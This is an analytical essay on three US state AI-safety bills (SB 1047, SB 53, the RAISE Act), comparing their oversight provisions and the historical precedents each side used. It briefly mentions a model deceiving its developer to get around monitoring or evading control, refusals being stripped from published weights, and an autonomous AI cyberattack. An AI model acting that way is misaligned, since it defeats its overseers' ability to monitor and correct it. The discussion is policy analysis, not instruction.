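# Disaster precedents in the debates over California's SB 1047 and SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

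## The three bills and the oversight they proposed

Between February 2024 and March 2026, lawmakers in California and New York debated three bills to regulate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. California's SB 1047 passed both houses of the legislature, but the governor vetoed it. Its narrower successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, became law that December, and three months later the legislature replaced nearly all of its text. All three addressed rare but very large harms, such as a biological weapon built with a model's help or a cyberattack that a model carries out by itself. In 2024 and 2025 no frontier model was known to have caused such harm, so supporters and opponents argued partly from the history of other industries and technologies.

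### SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. An April draft, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Models Act* (2024), lists Senators Roth and Stern as coauthors. The Senate passed the bill in May and the Assembly in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

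The version of SB 1047 that reached Governor Gavin Newsom, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in total and more than $100 million of computing at market prices. It also covered fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, that took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost over $10 million. A developer who spent less was not covered, however dangerous the resulting model. Newsom gave this as one of his reasons for vetoing the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

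The bill's central term was "critical harm", which meant any of these:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model conducts or gives precise instructions for;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does what would be a serious crime if a human did it;
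- other grave harms of comparable severity.

The definitions set no numerical threshold for "mass casualties". They excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so a developer would not have been responsible for harm caused by its model repeating a textbook.

SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a model, to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety framework, which the bill called a "safety and security protocol". Before release, the developer would have had to test the model, and could not have released it if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Courts would have decided much of what counted as unreasonable. They would have had to consider, among other things, how the developer's framework compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models, so industry practice would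 have set part of the legal standard.

The state attorney general was responsible for enforcement and could sue for damages and court orders. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, he could also seek a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, or up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, the maximum would be about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

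### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by three academic and policy leaders, which published its report in June 2025. Wiener had introduced SB 53 that January and revised it to follow the group's advice. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an official analysis from the bill's last days in the Assembly, describes it as "much narrower than its predecessor". The advocacy groups Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill, and Anthropic, a frontier developer, supported it. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased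 developer transparency for large AI models* (2025).

SB 53, enacted as the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (California Legislature, 2025), keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ operations but drops its cost test. Anyone who trains a model above that threshold is a "frontier developer" with some basic duties. Heavier duties fall on "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. The law replaces "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by the model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's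 or user's control.

The law mostly requires large developers to disclose how they handle such risks. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarize their risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model. The law sets no minimum standard for the framework's quality and drops the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller company that fails to report an incident breaks the law without facing that fine.

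### The RAISE Act

Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes carried the New York bill. The privacy professionals' association IAPP reports in *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* that the Senate passed it nearly unanimously on 12 June 2025. That version, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, resembled SB 1047 much more than SB 53. It covered developers who had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused through a weapon of mass destruction or a model's own criminal conduct. It barred the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of such harm, and it set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

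New York governors can sign a bill on the agreement that the legislature will soon amend it, through what is called a chapter amendment. California's constitution does not offer this option in the same form. While the RAISE Act awaited Governor Kathy Hochul's decision, MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* pointed out that she could negotiate specific changes to the wording in exchange for her signature. She did so and signed the bill in December 2025, with a memorandum complaining that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and on 27 March 2026 she signed the replacement, as DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts.

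The new text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the original article and adopts California's definitions almost word for word. It goes beyond California's law in a few places. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules, and large developers must register with it and pay its running costs. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

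| | SB 1047 as vetoed | SB 53 as signed | RAISE as passed, June 2025 | RAISE as amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing, or costly fine-tuning | Over 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Over $100 million spent on training frontier models | As SB 53 |
| Size of harm | Mass casualties or $500 million | More than 50 people or $1 billion | 100 people or $1 billion | As SB 53 |
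| Third-party audit | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | None |
| Incident report | 72 hours, to the attorney general | 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services; 24 hours to an appropriate authority if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, to the attorney general and the state's emergency services division | 72 hours, to the new office; 24 hours as in SB 53 |
| Whistleblower section | Employees, contractors and some advisers | Employees who handle safety risks | None | None |
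| Public body | Nine-member Board of Frontier Models | No new body | No new body | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Highest civil penalty | 10%, then 30%, of training compute cost | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### Four checks on a developer's word

Every version in the table leaves the developer to write its own safety framework, so someone else may need to check whether the framework is any good and whether the company follows it. SB 53's most basic check is a ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban addresses lying but not sincere mistakes. The four provisions at issue in these debates go further in different ways.

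In a third-party audit, an outside body checks whether a developer meets its legal duties or follows its own framework. The rationale is that a company's account of itself may be mistaken or flattering, and that an outsider with access to the records can tell. SB 1047's auditors would have tested compliance with the duties in the statute. SB 53 also had an audit clause until its last weeks in the legislature. An earlier committee analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*, describes yearly audits from 2030 of whether developers complied with their own safety protocols. Those audits would catch a developer that broke its protocol but pass one that followed a weak protocol.

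Incident reporting requires a developer to tell a public authority about specified harms, failures or near misses within a set time, so that officials can respond and perhaps see a pattern across companies. The assumption is that even honest predictions of safety will sometimes be wrong. The authority still relies on the developer to notice and disclose the failure. How early the warning comes depends on how each bill defines a reportable incident. Under SB 1047, the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, was reportable if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, the same theft becomes reportable once someone has died or been injured. SB 53 does cover one kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its own developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

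Whistleblower protection bars companies from punishing workers who report dangers or violations. It helps only when someone inside knows that the company's public claims are false or incomplete and the company would prefer to keep this quiet. It cannot expose a danger that nobody inside has noticed. SB 53 limits its special protections to employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. California's general whistleblower law covers other employees.

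A dedicated public body gives particular officials the ongoing job of reading what developers submit and learning enough to question it. The rationale is that safety claims about frontier models are too technical, and change too quickly, for a prosecutor who encounters them only in a single lawsuit. Early drafts of SB 1047 would have created the Frontier Model Division, a stronger body than the one in the final bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) described the Division in April as a state entity "to oversee the development of these models". The other provisions depend to some degree on a body of this kind, since auditors need standards and someone competent must read incident reports.

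### What an argument from precedent has to show

Lawyers use "precedent" for a past ruling that binds a court. In these debates the word has a looser sense, a past case offered as a guide to what a policy would do now. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. In the earlier case, a policy (or the lack of one) led to a certain outcome.
2. The present case resembles the earlier one in the respects that produced that outcome.
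3. So the same policy, or the same neglect, would probably lead to a similar outcome today.

Each kind of failure affects a different part of the argument. The first step fails if the history is wrong, which can happen even when every date is correct, because that step makes a claim about causes. An industry may have become safer before the rule credited with the improvement, or shrunk because its product was expensive rather than because of the regulator.

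An argument from precedent also fails if the cases differ in a way that matters. When the RAISE Act passed the Senate, its sponsor Gounardes (2025) asked, "Would you let your child ride in a car with no seatbelt or airbags?" The history is sound enough, but a seatbelt is a particular device whose effect engineers can measure in one crash after another. The bill prescribed no device. It told developers to write a safety plan and to judge for themselves whether a model was too risky to release. The comparison therefore supports only the general principle that dangerous products should have safeguards, which an opponent of the bill could accept.

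The last failure is harder to see from a single example. Both steps can be true and the case can still be untypical, because the speaker picked it to fit. Supporters of the bills looked for industries where regulation came late and people suffered, while opponents looked for technologies where regulation came early and progress stalled. To learn whether early regulation usually helps, one would also have to count the early rules that worked and the delays that did no harm, and nobody has much reason to bring those up at a hearing. A single well-documented case can show that outside auditors are able to do competent work in a technical industry, for instance, but not that they generally do.

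It also matters who drew a comparison and when. A comparison that a scholar made after the vote may be better than any the legislators heard, but it can't explain how they voted.

Even a precedent that passes all these tests may support one remedy but not another. The California working group compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which hid what they knew about smoking and lung cancer, and the Assembly committee repeated the comparison in defense of SB 53's transparency reports. The comparison supports those reports well because the companies' wrong was concealment, which disclosure requirements and whistleblower protections directly address. It gives much weaker support to incident reporting, since lung cancer develops over decades and there was no single event for a company to report within 72 hours or 15 days. It is also of little use for a model whose dangers its own developer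 has not discovered, because the tobacco companies had findings they could have disclosed and that developer may have none.

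## The supporters' case: industries that were regulated too late

When Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, he said the bill would apply "hard lessons learned over the last decade" about letting new technology grow unchecked, but he didn't say which technology he meant. His office's announcement, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, included endorsements from the machine learning researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, neither of whom mentioned an earlier industry. Hinton said that forty years ago nobody, himself included, would have predicted how far AI would come, which is closer to an argument that the past is a poor guide. More specific comparisons came later, mostly from the legislators carrying the bills.

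### Who compared AI with what

Most of Wiener's examples concerned the internet. In an August 2024 podcast interview, *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047* (Frazier, Wiener and Patja, 2024), he blamed the tech industry for the lack of federal laws on data privacy and net neutrality, and noted that Congress had done very little about social media. Later that month, Fortune (2024) quoted him saying that California had repeatedly stepped in "to fill the void left by Congressional inaction". In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he called the veto a missed chance for California to lead as it had on privacy and net neutrality. In the podcast, he also answered the warning that regulation would push AI companies out of California, saying that opponents of the state's 2018 privacy law had made the same prediction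 and it hadn't happened.

Supporters of SB 53 compared AI with a wider range of industries. Teri Olle, who directed Economic Security California, a sponsor of both California bills, told San Francisco Public Press that anyone who builds a factory immediately has to deal with environmental agencies over its wastewater, whereas "Tech has none of that." *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, released by Senator Scott Wiener's office while Governor Newsom was considering the bill, includes statements from two other supporters. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell said that AI companies faced fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops. Darius Emrani, a former self-driving-car engineer, said that transparency had made his old industry safer, but did not explain how.

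In City & State's *Meet the computer engineer-turned-lawmaker crafting New York's AI regulations* (March 2025), Alex Bores compared AI to a ball of uranium, which can become a bomb or power homes. He said that nuclear power needs "basic safety standards" if people are to get the benefits without the downsides. He called the analogy imperfect and did not mention any accident. Late that year he also drew comparisons with New York's cybersecurity rules and the tobacco companies. Andrew Gounardes, his partner in the state Senate, had used the seatbelt as a comparison.

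Of these examples, only social media and tobacco are clear cases of rules that came too late. With the privacy and cybersecurity laws, a state acted and the industry did not leave. The sandwich shop example shows a gap in the law but does not show what happens when lawmakers leave such a gap open.

None of the supporters whom Senator Scott Wiener's office quoted in its press releases at the launch of SB 1047, after the veto, or after the passage of SB 53 cited a nuclear accident, the testing of medicines, aircraft safety or the 2008 financial crisis as a precedent. Those releases cover a small part of a long debate, so other supporters may well have used these examples in hearings or op-eds.

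Assembled from several people's statements, the supporters' argument runs like this:

1. The companies that build frontier models warn that the models could soon help someone cause mass harm.
2. Those companies have promised to be careful, but competition wears such promises down.
3. In earlier industries, lawmakers waited until people were hurt.
4. Some of the harm that AI could do is impossible to undo.
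5. So lawmakers should impose safety duties before the first disaster.

### The companies' own warnings

Supporters could make the case for danger by quoting the developers. Gounardes, promoting the RAISE Act, cited OpenAI's finding that its latest model could help experts plan the reproduction of a known biological threat and was "on the cusp" of being able to help novices. OpenAI also reported that a model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on a test of virology skills, and Google warned that its system could soon help launch major cyberattacks, according to San Francisco Public Press. The tobacco comparison fits poorly here, since the tobacco companies denied that their product was dangerous, while the AI companies were publishing evidence of the danger.

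There are two reasons to doubt the warnings. A model can do well on a test without having built a weapon, and a company that calls its product dangerous is also advertising its power. Left-wing critics had long suspected AI safety advocates of hyping the technology in this way, according to Astral Codex Ten, a blog that covered SB 1047 from its supporters' side. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from San José, wanted any framework for AI risk to rest on "empirical data", KQED's *California Blinks* (2024) reported.

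Supporters replied that not all the warnings came from companies with something to sell. Gounardes also cited the International AI Safety Report, which warned of AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks and was overseen by a panel of advisers from 30 countries. Wiener told KQED that none of this was science fiction, because people were already trying to shut down electric grids and build chemical weapons, and the question was whether AI models would make it easier for them. That is fair, but Lofgren wanted someone to measure how much easier AI models would make it.

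Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had just finished two years on leave at OpenAI, gave a different answer in *In Support of SB 1047*. He told sceptical readers that anyone who thought current models were harmless should not object to liability, since it would cost companies almost nothing unless harm occurred. One reader correctly replied that the bill also required companies to write and file safety frameworks in advance, whether or not harm occurred. Aaronson's argument defends the bill's liability provisions well, but it does not defend the advance duties, which included a yearly audit.

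The supporters' evidence improved in November 2025, when Anthropic disclosed what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack to run without substantial human intervention. Anthropic believed a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. Bores told CNBC, in an interview reproduced in Newsio's *Here's what's in the RAISE Act* (2025), that it was shocking that the law hadn't required Anthropic to disclose the attack. Supporters could now cite a real event instead of a forecast, though nobody reported damage anywhere near the bills' thresholds. By then, the RAISE Act was the only one of the three bills still awaiting a decision.

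### Promises under competition

Wiener often said that SB 1047 only asked developers to do what they had already promised. In Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener (2025), *Sen. Scott Wiener on California Senate Bill 53*, he recalled that the developers' chief executives had pledged safety tests to Congress, at the White House and in Seoul, and then hated the idea of a law that would hold them to those pledges.

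In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Bores explained why a pledge might not hold even when the people making it mean it. He imagined that Company A spends six months on safety testing, while Company B spends three and releases its model first. Company A loses customers, so it cuts its testing to three months, then two, then one, though nobody wants to cause harm. Bores wrote that real developers were already shortening their safety evaluations, but he named none. A group of OpenAI insiders had publicly accused their company of recklessness in 2024.

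Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety backed SB 1047, said that most companies were already testing their models to comply with President Biden's executive order of October 2023, but he worried that a later president could rescind it (Goldman, 2024, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*). President Trump rescinded the order within hours of taking office.

The best objection to this argument is Bores's own statement to City & State that most of the large developers were "already mostly in compliance" with his bill. If so, competition hadn't yet done much to weaken their promises, and the law would change little. Bores replied that the bill set a floor, so that no company would have an economic incentive to rush ahead. A floor can be worth having even when every company already meets it, but the case for it then depends on a forecast of how companies will behave later.

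As evidence that minimum standards work, Bores pointed to New York's cybersecurity rules. The state imposed them on financial institutions in 2017, and in 2019 it required data security from any business handling New Yorkers' information. Businesses must run a security program, document it and notify the authorities of breaches, which is similar to what the RAISE Act would require of AI developers. The attorney general has won settlements under these laws, and the financial industry has not left New York, which is good evidence that such duties don't drive an industry away. The evidence that they improve safety is weaker. The settlements show that the state caught some firms breaking the rules, but Bores gave no figures on whether breaches became rarer. Breaches were also common long before 2017, so the people who wrote the rules knew what they were trying to prevent.

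If competition is the problem, the natural remedy is a minimum standard that binds every developer. The RAISE Act as passed came closest by banning unreasonably risky releases. Bores defended the ban by telling CNBC that the tobacco companies had kept selling a product they knew caused cancer. The comparison fits fairly well, because as Bores described the ban, it would apply to a developer whose own tests had found the danger. The tobacco case illustrates the problem, but it doesn't show that a release ban solves it, because the United States never took cigarettes off the market.

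Opponents fought hardest against that clause, Bores said, and it was dropped in the negotiations with Hochul. The agreed text only required developers to include a warning in their safety frameworks, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Wiener described SB 53 to Frazier and colleagues as "not mandating what they have to do", and he counted on public blowback to deter companies from neglecting safety. That may work, but a company under the pressure Bores described can respond by promising less in its published framework.

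### Social media and the cost of waiting

Wiener's use of social media as a precedent changed between the two California bills. In 2024 he cited it mainly to show that Congress wouldn't act and that a state should. By the summer of 2025 he was citing it as an example of regulating too late. "We obviously did nothing for many years around social media," he said at an SB 53 hearing covered by San Francisco Public Press, and he pointed to the problems that followed for children and with disinformation. Olle recalled that when social media was new, fifteen or more years earlier, people had said to "just wait till we see what happens". She thought regulating it now was like trying to put glitter back in the bag.

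By October, Wiener was making the argument more gently. He told Frazier and colleagues that social media had brought huge benefits as well as harm, and that "maybe we should have done something about that". He was also still making the point about Congress, saying that the country had almost no guardrails for social media, according to Mukherjee in the American Bazaar.

He and Olle had in mind mostly harm to teenagers: poor self-esteem, bullying and worse mental health. In 2024 the US Surgeon General called for warnings on the platforms like those on cigarette packs. Researchers still dispute how much of the damage social media caused, partly because teenagers who are already unhappy may spend more time online. The courts were also slow. In March 2026, six months after SB 53 became law, Fortune reported that Meta and YouTube had lost a landmark case over harm to a child and owed $3 million,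 with punitive damages still to come.

Supporters can draw one solid lesson from this, that waiting for proof can take well over a decade while the industry grows rich enough to resist regulation. In Zeff (2025), *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, an interviewer asked Wiener what twenty years of technology had taught him about holding Silicon Valley to account. He answered that some of the wealthiest companies in history had been able to stop federal regulation. The lesson applies readily to AI. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Three months later it announced that it would spend millions to defeat Bores in his race for Congress, according to Newsio.

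The comparison with social media is much less useful as a guide to sudden catastrophe. Social media's harm, whatever its extent, built up gradually among millions of people who were using the products as intended. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers only large single incidents. If California had passed a social media law with that definition in 2010, the platforms could have complied fully while everything Wiener and Olle regret still happened, because no single incident would have crossed the threshold. Neither of them said which rule in 2010 would have helped.

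Social media is a better precedent for other AI bills. Wiener mentioned to Frazier and colleagues that people were upset about chatbots that encourage children to kill themselves. While SB 53 was on Newsom's desk, he was also considering bills about chatbots designed to keep people engaged. Those harms look like the ones from social media, where a product competes for a young user's attention and the damage builds up over months.

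The supporters also disagreed about how disaster would arrive. Aaronson thought SB 1047 would matter most if the dangers of AI grew gradually, leaving governments time to respond step by step as they had with earlier technologies. He expected it to be about as useful against a sudden leap in AI's power as "a piece of tissue paper in the path of an approaching tank". Nathan Calvin, whose organization co-sponsored the bill, warned after the veto that catastrophic threats might materialize quickly. The harms of social media fit Aaronson's gradual scenario, but if Calvin is right, governments will not have fifteen years to notice their mistake with AI.

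### Harm that cannot be undone

One of Aaronson's readers argued that regulating AI now was like regulating the first car manufacturers before anyone had died in a car accident, and that it would make more sense to learn what harm AI actually does and regulate then. Other readers replied that we certify airplanes and boats, and that cars have to pass crash tests. These replies don't fully answer him. Engineers can design good crash tests because thousands of real crashes have shown what happens to the people inside, and nobody had a comparable record for a cyberattack or an epidemic that a model helped to cause.

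The better reply is that waiting works for cars because each crash kills only a few people, and investigators learn from it how to make the next car safer. Aaronson gave a hypothetical case where waiting would fail. A company discovers that its model can help someone engineer a pandemic, trains it to refuse such requests, and then publishes the model's weights so that anyone can run it. Someone else uses a day of computing to remove the refusals and publishes the result, and a third person uses that version to start a pandemic that kills ten million people. Once the company has published the weights, it can't recall them, because other people already have copies.

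Calvin made the same argument in terms of stakes. He quoted the California working group, which wrote in its report that inaction would be extremely harmful if the people who see the most extreme risks are right, though the group was uncertain whether they are. His argument depended only on the chance of their being right not being negligible and the cost of the law being small by comparison.

The argument for acting before harm occurs is the strongest part of the supporters' case, and it would hold just as well without the precedents of tobacco and social media. When the Senate sent SB 1047 to Newsom, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, praised the legislature for "the truly historic step of working proactively". If that step was historic, lawmakers can't have acted before the harm very often, so there is little record of how well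 it works.

The fact that other industries were regulated too late also doesn't show that any particular duty is a good one. A reader called Neil argued on Aaronson's blog that under SB 1047, companies would all file much the same safety framework, because the best defense in court would be to have done what everyone else did. If that shared approach contained a mistake, every company would fail in the same way. The worry has some basis, since the bill made industry practice part of the legal standard. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also objected in June 2024 that the regulation came too early and that the industry should first reach a consensus on its safety policies, according to Goldman.

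Supporters replied that a first law could be imperfect. Aaronson wrote that legislators could always pass a better one once someone worked out what it should contain. That is true if the first law is merely useless, but it is less reassuring if the law leads every company into the same mistake. SB 53 is a better answer to Neil because it relies on disclosure. Andreas Stuhlmüller, the head of the AI company Elicit, supported it because it would provide "the evidence we need to make informed policy decisions about AI". When nobody yet knows what the right rules are, requiring disclosure is less risky than requiring companies to meet a standard that may be wrong, although it also does less to stop a company from carrying out a bad plan it has disclosed.

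### What an accident would do to the industry

Some supporters argued that AI companies needed the rules for their own sake. Opponents said that regulation kills innovation, and Bores answered that "catastrophic failure" was "what actually destroys industries". Sunny Gandhi of the youth group Encode Justice, a co-sponsor of SB 1047, said after the veto that an AI system might disrupt the financial system, shut down the power grid or create biological weapons, which would make the public distrust AI even more. The host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, introducing Bores in the episode *The RAISE Act*, hoped that minimal standards now would help avoid a crisis, "real or perceived", that led to knee-jerk rules later.

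Gandhi worried that an accident would turn the public against the technology, and the podcast host worried that it would make legislators overreact. A frightening incident that killed nobody could be enough to cause either reaction, which makes this argument easier to believe than the argument from mass casualties.

One could also reply to this argument that companies already have every reason to prevent an accident that would be so bad for the industry. Bores's story about the two competitors helps answer this, though he didn't apply it to this point. The company that cuts its testing gets all the benefit of releasing first, while the public's anger after an accident falls on its careful rivals as well. Each company therefore has less reason to be careful than would be best for the industry as a whole, and a common rule could benefit firms that would never adopt it alone.

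Bores gave no example of an industry that a catastrophe had destroyed. Nuclear power comes to mind, and he had already compared AI with uranium, but neither he nor Gandhi nor the podcast host mentioned a reactor accident. It would have been a weaker example than it seems. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 hardened opposition to nuclear power in the United States, but utilities had already been cancelling reactors for several years as costs rose. The plant also had a dedicated federal regulator, so the accident is a poor example of rules coming too late.

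After the veto, supporters also warned the industry that delay could bring a worse bill, even without an accident. According to Astral Codex Ten, some of them said that regulation was inevitable, that SB 1047 was the best deal the big companies would ever get, and that anti-tech socialists would write the next bill. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had opposed SB 1047, urged them not to join forces with the unions and other critics of the industry, and suggested splitting the bill into smaller ones on audits, whistleblowers and transparency. SB 53, the next year's bill, was much closer to Ball's suggestion than to what the supporters had warned of. It kept the whistleblower and transparency parts and faced far less opposition from the companies.

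## The opponents' case: technologies regulated too early

Opponents of SB 1047 also argued from history, but they mostly compared AI with useful inventions and only occasionally cited a law that had gone wrong. The comparisons below all come from the 2024 debate over that bill. Bores said opponents of the later RAISE Act concentrated on its ban on unreasonably risky releases.

### What opponents compared AI with

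The best-known comparison is with the electric motor. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who once led Google's AI lab Google Brain, had already used it in a statement to the US Senate, calling Nikola Tesla's motor a technology, as distinct from the products that contain one. He used it against SB 1047 in *Blenders Versus Bombs*, a letter to his newsletter's readers after the state Senate vote of May 2024, and again in Time on 29 August, a month before the veto. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, endorsed Ng's argument on 12 July in a post that Fortune (2024) reproduced, and said the bill would "essentially kill open source AI".

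The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener on 2 August and compared SB 1047's thresholds with the export controls on supercomputers in the 1990s. Four days later, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024) defended open-source development in a Fortune opinion piece, listing what she saw as its benefits. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener the next day and pointed to Europe, where Meta had just withheld a model. None of them mentioned Britain's Red Flag Act or nuclear power, two familiar examples of regulation holding a technology back.

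In the strongest version of their case, opponents argue that nobody has shown frontier models can cause the disasters the bill describes. They say a law written now would be based on today's models and soon become outdated, and that big companies could afford to comply but small ones couldn't. Because the same model can serve both a student and a criminal, they want lawmakers to regulate how people use models rather than the models themselves.

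### Harms that nobody has demonstrated

Lofgren made the argument from evidence most carefully. In her letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), she wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy". The bill relied on guidance from NIST, the federal standards agency, that did not yet exist, and no standardized tests could confirm that a model was able to cause critical harm. She saw little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation, which the bill didn't address.

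Wiener's *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) came four days later. He said that about thirty other AI bills were still moving through the legislature, including several about deepfakes and discrimination. NIST had just published a detailed draft on managing the misuse of powerful models, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both named help with weapons as a potential threat. If lawmakers waited until the standards were completely clear, he wrote, they would never pass anything.

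That answers the complaint about deepfakes, but it only weakly answers the one about missing tests. A developer can't determine from a draft of best practices whether its model is dangerous. If nobody can measure the danger, a developer can't be sure it has met a duty to prevent it, but it also can't show that its model is safe. The lack of tests is therefore an argument against a precise legal standard, but not for leaving developers alone. The bill's final version required only "reasonable care", a standard courts routinely apply to people who act under uncertainty.

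Lofgren supported the bill's whistleblower protections, which fits her argument, since people who think the evidence is thin have good reason to want rules that would produce more of it. An *Open Letter* urging Newsom to veto the bill asked for regulation "grounded in evidence", and the Andreessen Horowitz partner Martin Casado (2024) made a similar argument after the veto in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*. The demand is hard to dispute, but in practice it favors waiting unless somebody has the job of collecting the evidence.

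The Nation (2024) complained that companies that had talked of human-level AI within five years were now saying it was too soon to regulate. This is a fair criticism of the companies but not of Lofgren, who had regarded the extreme risks as hypothetical all along.

### Rules that go out of date

In the 1990s the United States required licenses to export computers above a set speed to certain countries. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that those limits would now apply to smartphones, since an iPhone 14 performs 15.8 trillion operations a second. In an interview on its website, the firm also claimed that Apple's Macintosh G4 would have counted as a national security threat under "this bill's parameters".

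The G4 claim is wrong. The G4 exceeded export limits on computing speed, while SB 1047 counted the total operations used to train a model. An iPhone 14 running without a break would need about 200,000 years to perform 10²⁶ of them. The broader point still holds, because any fixed threshold becomes outdated when computers improve this fast. But the government raised the export limits several times, including within months of the G4 crossing one in 1999, so a threshold can keep up if someone has the power to change it.

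SB 1047 covered a model only if its training passed both a computing threshold and a cost threshold, and computing gets cheaper. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, projected in 2024 that the cost of a 10²⁶-operation training run would fall from about $155 million that year to $31 million by 2029, which would have put the run outside the law. So the bill would more likely have failed by missing capable models than in the way the firm feared, and Newsom made a related objection when he vetoed it.

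Andreessen Horowitz also predicted that the number of covered models would at least triple within a year. It counted models trained with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, but that was the bill's threshold for fine-tuning an existing covered model. The threshold for a new model was more than three times as high.

Wiener answered the charge of rigidity by saying that the bill referred to NIST standards and industry practice, which would change with the technology. Opponents also objected to flexibility. The firm complained that the proposed Frontier Model Division could change the thresholds from 2027 with no limits on that power. Daniel Jeffries, who ran an AI startup, told Goldman that nobody wanted "a small unelected board implementing vague safety standards on a whim". A narrower power with stated criteria would have met the firm's complaint. Someone who rejects both a fixed threshold and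 any official who could adjust it is objecting to having a threshold at all.

### Who pays for compliance

Ng and Andreessen Horowitz warned that only large companies could afford the "armies of lawyers" the bill would require. Li predicted harm to universities and "little tech". Trade associations said in a floor letter published by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) that the bill's impact went far beyond "Big Tech".

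Wiener replied that the $100 million threshold left out startups. Andreessen Horowitz called the threshold "largely meaningless" because several startups had raised more than that to pay for training. But a company can raise $100 million without spending it all on one model, and a company that does spend that much can probably afford legal advice. Li also had a stake, as her startup, World Labs, had raised $230 million, Fortune (2024) reported. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, gave Goldman a better version of the objection. He said that public bodies, charities and coalitions of researchers also train models, and that scientists and regulators learn a lot from them. SB 53 partly met this objection by reserving its heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

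Ng also wrote that some companies selling access to closed models would hate to compete with free ones and had lobbied for rules to hobble them. This was the worry about regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the industry's biggest firms. It fits SB 1047 poorly, because Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed the bill, according to Kohler's *All Eyes on Sacramento* (2024).

The argument about open source is stronger. Open-source developers publish their code, or a model's weights, for anyone to use and change. Li credited this community with innovations "ranging from GPS to MRIs to the internet itself". The internet is a good example, since it runs on open standards and a great deal of free software, but GPS is not. The US military built it, owns the satellites and deliberately degraded the civilian signal until 2000, and companies still built products on it. Li and Lofgren both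 argued that people would hesitate to build on a model that its developer could switch off. The history of GPS suggests that they would accept that risk, as does the fact that many businesses already rent access to closed models.

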